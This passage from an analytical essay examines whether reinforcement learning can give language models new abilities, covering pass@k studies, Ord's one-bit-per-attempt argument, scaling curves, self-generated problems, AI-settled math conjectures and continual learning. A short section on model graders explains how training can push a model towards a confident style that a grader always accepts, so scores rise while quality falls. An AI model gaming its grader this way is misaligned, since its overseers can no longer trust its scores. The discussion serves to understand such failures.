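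Sharpening can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It finishes the whole job about once in a million attempts ($0.5^{20}$). If training raises the success rate on each step to 98%, the model finishes the job about two times out of three. Training has only sharpened the individual steps, which the base model could already do in a couple of tries, but it has made the whole job practical for the first time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point about many of METR's tasks, which models could not do, however much computing they used at inference, until developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

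Both readings matter for superintelligence. A model that works reliably on long tasks may go well beyond what people can do in a lifetime. But if reinforcement learning only selects among ideas that the base model already has a fair chance of producing, it will not find useful ideas that the base model would almost never produce.

### Problems the base model rarely or never solves

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and took measures to keep its attempts varied. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL went beyond the base model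 on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had seen. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

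Their analysis of how the models solved problems also gives mixed results. On average, the trained model used 2.66 different approaches per question in a sample of attempts, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of invention, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing strategies can increase or reduce the range of problems a model solves in a fixed number of attempts, so the BoxNet gain doesn't require a new strategy either.

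Sun and colleagues provide the strongest case that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. They turned Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all of its 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected when every attempt in a group fails. The researchers then gave partial credit for the fraction of tests that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with hardly any programs passing every test. When they went back to rewarding only complete success, the model's success rate on the family stayed under 1% for roughly 450 steps and then rose suddenly to 100%.

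Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps. The partial credit apparently took the model from never succeeding to succeeding often enough to learn. Learning by prediction also requires occasional success, which is why it can improve a model's chemistry but not teach it to invert a hash. In a second set of tasks, Sun and colleagues found that learned skills carried over to harder and recombined problems but mostly failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

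A few worked examples can also get a model started. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. This method works well for catching up with a teacher, but it can't help a model that is already ahead of every teacher.

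Base models often lack a way to combine skills they already have. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 58% to 78%. In Qu's experiments with small models, even a model that performed every component reliably could fail to improve if it never happened to combine them during training. A modest number of examples of the combination fixed this.

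In chess, researchers can measure how training changes the probability a model gives each move. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, gave them examples of written-out analysis, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. This explains how a model can solve more puzzles on its first attempt without solving many more when given 16 attempts.

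These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems its base model would not solve in a practical number of attempts, but only if the model occasionally succeeds, gets credit for partial progress or is given a few examples. Otherwise, more training on the same problem does nothing.

### One bit per attempt

Even with a foothold, the feedback is thin. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, compares how much information a model can receive in each kind of training. Late in pretraining, every token of text still tells the model about 3 bits that it couldn't predict. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then find out only whether the answer was right. If it succeeds with probability $p$, that result carries

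$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is at most 1, when $p$ is one half. At a 1% success rate it is only 0.08. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 30,000 times less than pretraining provides. For agents that write a million tokens per task, the gap is a factor of three million.

Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that some information is more valuable than other information. For example, knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Credit for partial success can also raise the limit. o1's large lead over GPT-4o would be hard to explain if ability depended only on the number of bits.

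In principle, training needs to supply only about 13 bits of information ($\log_2 10{,}000$) to pick out a solution that the base model writes once in 10,000 attempts. Teaching the model a new field of chemistry takes vastly more. Reinforcement learning can therefore be an efficient way to sharpen abilities the base model already has in part, but a very inefficient way to give it a body of knowledge. Ord similarly guesses that the training will produce depth in the areas it targets but less of the breadth that came as a by-product of pretraining.

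### How far more computing power goes

Khatri and colleagues measured what additional training buys in over 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that a model's success rate $R$ on new problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power $C$ grows:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters,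 and it correctly predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

A ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one method, so it is not strong evidence against claim (b). Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, although this doesn't change what the base model knows. Letting the model write longer attempts also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the training. One run levelling off is therefore weak evidence of how far the approach can go with better methods, harder problems and bigger models.

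A ceiling is also hard to detect before a run reaches it. Cheng and colleagues took the first 200 steps of two runs and fitted both this curve and a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount. The two fits were often nearly identical. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. They note that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark.

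Ord gives the most pessimistic estimate in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, based on the slopes of charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On AIME problems, letting o1 think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from longer thinking would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Combining this with other estimates, Ord calculates that an improvement equivalent to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much.

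Early gains were nevertheless cheap because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase raises the bill from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, and each one after that multiplies the bill by nearly ten. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the two costs were already equal for that model by July 2025. Ord expected at most one more cheap jump.

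Epoch AI thinks there is too little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 chart, the chart had few points, and better methods can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as ordinary GRPO. Epoch also doubts that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, another OpenAI model got about the same score with 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost.

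The argument from information also has a gap. If every bit takes 30,000 times as much compute to obtain, the whole curve shifts to the right on a logarithmic chart, but its slope stays the same. The argument explains a shallow slope only if the compute needed per bit keeps rising during training. That may happen as attempts get longer, but it is a separate claim, and OpenAI's charts don't show whether it is true.

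Later evidence suggests that the slope also depends on pretraining. Shen and colleagues gave weak and strong base models the same post-training, a comparison that OpenAI's figures don't allow. Models with a lower pretraining loss were better at chess puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in magnitude. Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. This supports Pachocki's view that post-training draws on what a model learned in pretraining. It also means that Ord's slope, measured on models from 2024 and 2025, need not hold for the better base models of 2026.

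The best way to divide computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changes as the total grows. For one small chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. The largest of these models had a billion parameters, so the exact shares may not carry over to leading LLMs. But the shift makes it unlikely that developers face a simple choice between two methods, one of which no longer improves models.

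OpenAI's models kept improving at about the usual pace after Ord's essay of October 2025, but their pretraining was also improving again, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning could still produce gains with little compute. Models trained with reinforcement learning have also made mathematical discoveries, which would be surprising if the method could only refine known solutions.

### Models that set their own problems

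Reinforcement learning also uses up training problems, because a model learns nothing more from a problem once it solves it every time. Harder problems with reliable answers take experts time to write. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty because it played against itself, so its opponent was always as good as it was.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a way to get something similar for an LLM. The model proposes a small program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the true output. The computer rejects programs that are unsafe or give different results on different runs. This yields three types of problem: predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that makes the program produce a given output, and writing a program from examples of what it should do. The model then tries to solve these problems, and the computer checks its answers. Nobody has to supply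 problems or solutions, but the method still starts from a pretrained model.

The problems must be the right difficulty, because the model gets eight equal rewards for a problem it always solves or never solves. A proposer can easily produce impossible problems, for example by giving the solver a hash program and an output and asking for the input. The proposer therefore needs a reward for problems that the solver gets right some of the time.

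Even then, nothing ensures that the problems are worth solving. In Go, every improvement helps to win the game, which is the whole aim. But a model can generate endless programs of moderate difficulty that teach it only to trace odd programs. It is also unlikely to propose a problem that needs an idea new to it, because it generates problems from patterns it has already learned. Training that makes its answers less varied could have the same effect on the problems it proposes. *Composition-RL* partly avoids this by building new problems out of ones that people had already found worthwhile, but the method then depends on the supply of those original problems.

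Outside programming and formal proof, a computer can't supply the right answer. A model can treat the most common answer among its own attempts as correct, but when most attempts share a mistake, training rewards that mistake and makes it more common. Self-generated tasks can therefore extend training a long way where a computer can supply the right answer, but elsewhere the quality of the check limits how far training can go.

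## How far do the gains reach beyond work that can be checked automatically?

Dearnaley's *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a lack of superhuman text will slow models' progress. In 2023, amid rumours about OpenAI's Q* project, he added a postscript that made an exception for fields where a machine can check answers quickly, reliably and cheaply. His examples were mathematics, physical actions in simulated environments and "perhaps" coding. He thought models might generate their own training data in these fields and become far better than any human, but he doubted that such fields cover everything science and engineering require. He therefore thought AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1000 might arrive long before AI scientists at that level, because finding out whether a piece of science is correct and valuable takes much longer.

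Three years later, the forecast about mathematics looks accurate. The one about science is harder to judge because models have also improved at work that nobody can check quickly.

### Open problems that AI has settled

The mathematical results of October to December 2026 are the strongest evidence that systems built on LLMs can go beyond the human record. One of them overturned an assumption that hundreds of papers had relied on, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, starts from a simple question: given a logical expression in $n$ true-or-false variables, how long does it take to find out whether any assignment of values makes it true? In the version called 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods existed,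 but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable, so that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm needs at least

$$T(n) \ge 2^{cn}$$

steps in the worst case. To refute this, one needs an algorithm that runs in $2^{o(n)}$ steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. An exponent of $n/\log_2 n$ would do. It is about 10% of $n$ for a thousand variables and 5% for a million, and it eventually falls below any fixed fraction.

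On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released such algorithms. The one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also solves a harder problem, counting how many assignments make the expression true. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called the refutation of the hypothesis the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). Experts had thought the hypothesis was probably true, so the model was not just reproducing their opinion.

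The refutation has no direct practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. But the ideas were clear enough for people to build on. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

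Earlier in October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two variables, and the value of either one fixes the value of the other. It states that if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where almost none can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for 3-SAT and thousands of other problems. One of the proof's many consequences concerns an algorithm from the 1990s that splits a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8% of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing any better percentage is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying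 that the proof's construction is completely new. This is one expert's view of one proof, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only recombine what people have already written.

In December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, the decades-old question of whether a basic fact about matrices also holds in infinitely many dimensions. Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, which the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, so the matrix maps the line through that vector into itself. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space likewise maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. Anthropic's five-page paper, signed by Claude, constructs an operator that has no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas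 y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Fortnow called "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) describes OpenAI's solutions to what she considers the two big open problems in optimization.

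The leading results came from internal models, so it is hard to tell how general those models are. Anthropic's abstract mentions an "internal research Claude model". The name suggests that it is related to the company's general assistants, but we don't know what extra training it had. The evidence from a public model is clearer. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find a deterministic linear-time algorithm for connecting a network with the smallest total weight, a problem that had been open for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes them as writing that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. This shows that a general-purpose model can do original work in theoretical computer science.

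All of these problems were already famous, so the models did not have to decide which questions were worth asking. In most research, that decision is hard to check.

### What a proof checker leaves to judgement

Lean, the program that checked many of these proofs, verifies that each step follows from earlier ones, but not that the theorem in its formal language means the same as the theorem in the paper. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check that. Szeider did so for OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a running time that is longer than the paper's but still subexponential. At Anthropic, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models also compared it with the printed version, according to *Anthropic's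 AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026). Reviewing a Lean proof takes much less judgement than an ordinary review, because Lean checks the proof and a reader has to compare only the theorem and its definitions with the paper's.

Proofs in ordinary prose are less reliable. OpenAI released its first large batch of results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. The mistake was found quickly because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. A proposal for a research programme is harder to check, because much of the evidence about whether it was a good idea arrives only after someone has carried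 it out.

### From physics problems to research judgement

Several tests from the second half of 2026 cover work that is progressively harder to check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) has 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR gave models long tasks with checkable answers and some open-ended ones. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten tasks. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades software changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention.

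| Work | Standard for success | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations in theoretical physics | Correct final answer | 49 of 50 (GPT-6 Astra) | A world expert typically needs about a day or less for each |
| METR's long tasks, mostly software | Checkable answer | 50% on tasks of up to 27 hours | The hours are a skilled person's working time |
| Controlling a simulated humanoid | Success in the simulation | 61 of 100 episodes (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – |
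| Changes to software projects | A maintainer would merge the change | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | The maintainer's standard |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | Finished without help | 46% in October | 2 to 4 hours of a person's time |
| Designing AI evaluations | METR's staff find the design useful | None | METR's own research needs |

Success is generally lower on tasks that need more judgement, but the tasks also differ in length and difficulty, so these results alone don't show that checkability is the cause. The humanoid task is an exception. Dearnaley listed physical actions beside mathematics because a simulator can check them automatically, yet the best language model still failed 39 episodes. It is striking that a language model can do this at all, but its performance is not "far superhuman".

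The physics result is close to what Dearnaley expected for mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's answers cost under $3 each on average. Graders first marked several of them wrong, but those answers were right, and the model had found errors in the human solutions. But a physicist had already defined these calculations, so the result doesn't show that the model could have chosen them itself.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, from about an hour in March 2025. Human completion times for the longest tasks are less reliable than they used to be. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.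 Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

OpenAI reports lower but also quickly rising success rates on its own research tasks. Between March and October, the rate doubled from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Developers can test inference code fairly easily, so a task can evidently be checkable and still be hard for an agent.

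A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of very roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the gap may arise because the people in METR's comparison are new to the project, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the code. A job that takes an insider two hours might take a newcomer most of a day. Naam instead attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing unusually tidy tasks, because they need ones that a machine can mark as a success or a failure. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with roughly nine and six hours in estimates based on METR's chart.

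One objection to Naam's comparison is that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate can't be done, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only when the tasks are very short. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon less, because the agent needs to succeed at only 59% of the others. If many tasks are impossible, the 80% figures exaggerate the gap in skill, but the failures still matter to a manager who needs dependable work.

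Models do worst where success depends on expert opinion, as with METR's evaluation designs. But Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told *MIT Technology Review* that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". No model passed Hong's trial on Epoch's own work, which also suggests a weakness in judgement.

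Lee suggests that this difficulty will grow as tasks get longer. Over weeks or months, goals change, one task depends on another, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Organisations struggle to judge people's work under these conditions too. An AI system might be better or worse than users expect from its benchmark scores, and they might not find out for a long time.

### Does skill carry over, or does each field need its own training?

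There are two main explanations for progress outside mathematics and coding. Learning to solve checkable problems may teach general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing contradictions and abandoning a bad approach, which also help with a legal brief or a research plan. Alternatively, skills may transfer only to problems similar to those in training, so developers have to build new training tasks and ways to grade them for every field. Current training methods could produce superhuman judgement as a by-product of superhuman mathematics if skills transfer broadly, but otherwise a model could prove theorems that nobody else can and still be a mediocre strategist.

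Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that AI is just a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. One of his examples is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, which compares how experts and models score over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

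Todd also cites a test of research taste, the skill of choosing good problems and experiments. A model designs experiments to improve an outcome, such as how well another model does a task after extra training. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less computing power, so the test can measure part of research taste. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. However, the test gives the model its goal, so it doesn't measure whether the model can pick a worthwhile one.

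Some of Todd's other evidence is weaker. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-written text to passages by famous authors over half the time, and books that are more than a quarter AI-generated bring in about 10% of book revenue. These figures show that people like or buy the writing. Developers can also quickly and easily collect preferences for short passages and train on them, so these preferences are little evidence about work whose quality takes years to judge.

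Todd's evidence counts against the claim that AI improves only at checkable work, but it does not show why AI improves at other work. Rapid progress in law or philosophy could come from skill carried over from mathematics. It could also come from training on legal tasks, or from better pretraining, which helps with every subject.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It examined whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where developers had concentrated their reinforcement learning. On the fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, progress continued at its old pace. WeirdML is also a programming test with automatic scoring, but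 a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. If reinforcement learning on code produced a broadly useful skill, we would expect it to help on a similar test like WeirdML too. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a modest acceleration.

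Small experiments also suggest limits to how well skills transfer. For instance, the model that Sun and colleagues trained on Manufactoria puzzles mostly failed when a puzzle needed a different kind of solution. A large model trained on thousands of kinds of problem may generalise better than a small one trained on a few, so this result is only suggestive.

Todd also argues, without assuming that skill carries over, that checkability is a matter of degree and that the usual training methods still work when feedback is slow, but take longer. The delay depends on the number of rounds. Yue and colleagues trained a model for 450 rounds of attempts and updates. That many rounds would involve seven and a half hours of waiting if each check took a minute, but about 112 years if each check were a three-month laboratory experiment, however many experiments ran side by side. Developers would have to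 manage with far fewer rounds or find a faster substitute for the experiment. One substitute is to have the model predict the results of experiments that people have already run, so that developers can grade the predictions immediately. This could teach the model a great deal about how experiments turn out, but much less about experiments unlike any that people have tried.

Dearnaley's postscript was therefore right about the order in which abilities would arrive, with mathematics pulling ahead. Its prediction that science would take "a long time" to catch up is doubtful. The wait will be short if Todd's two-year estimate is right, but that estimate is for human-level performance at tasks such as scoring arguments. Dearnaley meant scientists as far beyond people as his imagined mathematicians, and none of the trends in these benchmarks extends to that level.

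### When models do the grading

If each field needs its own training, developers need a way to grade attempts in fields without a proof checker or a set of tests. Human experts are slow and expensive, so the obvious substitute is another model. But such a grader would have to score arguments, and METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical ones.

A grader can make mistakes and still be useful for training. Suppose a model writes 1,000 research proposals, of which 10 are good, and the grader accepts 9 of the good ones and 50 of the 990 bad ones. Most of the accepted proposals are bad, but if the mistakes are random, training still favours good proposals, because a good one has a 90% chance of a reward and a bad one only about 5%. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more harmful. If all 50 bad proposals use a confident style that the grader always accepts, the model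 is rewarded more often for that style than for quality. Training will then push the model towards the style, and the grader's scores will rise while the proposals get worse.

Using several copies of the same model as graders averages out random errors but not a blind spot they all share. The same problem could affect Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude leads. That estimate relies partly on Claude's ratings, as The Rundown AI notes, so it could be wrong in a way that more ratings would not reveal.

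Redwood's benchmark grades models against expert judgments, so a model that judged an argument better than the experts did would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The same thing happened in *TheoPhysEval*, but the graders could recheck the calculation and see that the model was right. In philosophy or research strategy there may be no calculation to recheck, so a model could surpass humans in those fields without its scores showing it.

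Researchers could test whether skill carries over by giving one copy of a base model reinforcement learning only on mathematics and code, then comparing it with a copy without that training on judgements that neither was trained to make. Real outcomes would be a better standard for grading those judgements than another model's opinion. For example, if the base model's training data ended in 2025, both copies and a group of human experts could rank AI research proposals from that year, and researchers could compare the rankings with how the projects had turned out by the end of 2026. Researchers would have to carry out some of the proposals that nobody else pursued, because those would otherwise have no outcome. If the copy trained on mathematics and code ranked proposals clearly better than the other copy, even after both had learned to follow the same instructions, that would be good evidence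 that skill carries over. If it improved only after training on research proposals, the case for separate training in each field would be much stronger.

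## Can a trained model keep learning, and learn from little data?

A person who moves into a new field improves by working and making mistakes, without anyone designing a training run for it. LLMs have only a weak version of this ability. Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, so nothing users tell it later changes those weights. Training before release also takes far more data than any person ever sees. People who doubt claim (b), that today's recipe leads to superintelligence, most often point to the lack of continual learning and poor data efficiency.

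### Six months on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made the best-known argument about continual learning in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, though short jobs with text in and text out ought to suit an LLM. He still hired people because they get better at the work. Over the months, his editors had learned many small things about what the audience likes and what interests him, while a model started from the same point every day.

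Patel compares prompting an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At a student's first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel thinks LLM users are in the teacher's position because they can only improve the prompt. Models do learn within a session, though. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions became good, but it lost that understanding when the session ended.

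He concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work. He also expects AI to surpass people quickly once continual learning works, because copies of a single model could work in every job in the economy at once and pool what they learn.

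The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference is one of degree. People at work notice what went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models do this less well because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary extra training would fix models' trouble with Patel's podcast tasks, and that lack of experience usually wasn't what held models back. In mid-2025, for example, agents failed at three-hour programming jobs mostly because they got confused.

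That last point is weaker now that METR measures time horizons of up to 27 hours. As agents get confused less often, a lack of experience may account for more of their remaining failures. Time horizons can't test this, because the people in METR's comparison are also new to the project.

Patel raised the video editor example with Anthropic's chief executive in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 podcast interview. Amodei answered that users of coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. By reading the codebase, he said, the model picks up what a new employee might take six months to learn. Patel objected that programming is unusual, because a codebase records most of what a programmer needs to know and few other jobs leave such a record.

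Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is less worried than Patel. He calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that fascinates researchers but doesn't need to be solved. He thinks bigger systems with more context will end up indistinguishable from human learners.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also questions why the labs pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He argues that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. Amodei replied in the interview that the environments are not meant to cover every skill, because he expects models to generalise from a broad range of practice tasks. He compared this to GPT-2, which began to generalise after learning from a broad sample of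 the web, whereas GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of stories and generalised badly. Even if models learn quickly, it also makes economic sense to teach a common skill once and copy it. Patel accepts this for browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

### Can a model imitate the process of learning?

There is also a more theoretical argument that a model trained by imitation can't reproduce years of learning, however well it imitates people at any one moment. The example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random weights and changing them over a million steps until it plays well. Someone then trains a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, to predict the program's moves throughout this process, and freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer may imitate the program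 well at any stage it has seen. To imitate later stages, it would have to work out how further changes to the program's weights would affect the program's play, using only its own fixed weights and whatever it can compute while reading.

A perfect predictor could work out what a learner will know after millions of updates by searching through all possible programs, finding the learning algorithm and running it. A transformer can only settle on the fixed computation that comes closest. In practice, the only way to find out what the learner will know is to carry out the updates, in which case the learning comes from the updates rather than from imitation.

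Proponents of this argument accept that an LLM can imitate someone who has just spent a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, because such people have written plenty of text. They deny that the LLM can reproduce the month of study in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has written about. If a datacentre full of human geniuses were sealed for a hundred years, they would develop whole new sciences, each building on the last. LLMs with frozen weights would have to keep all those sciences as text in their context. The proponents doubt that a model could understand a radically new science from a textbook in its context, let alone extend it.

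One reply is that an LLM with a database already learns in the everyday sense, since it can record a fact and use it years later. The counterargument is that storing information is different from acquiring a new way of thinking. No set of notes can replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into an expert at 35. Similarly, GPT-2 could not match GPT-5 however much information its context window held.

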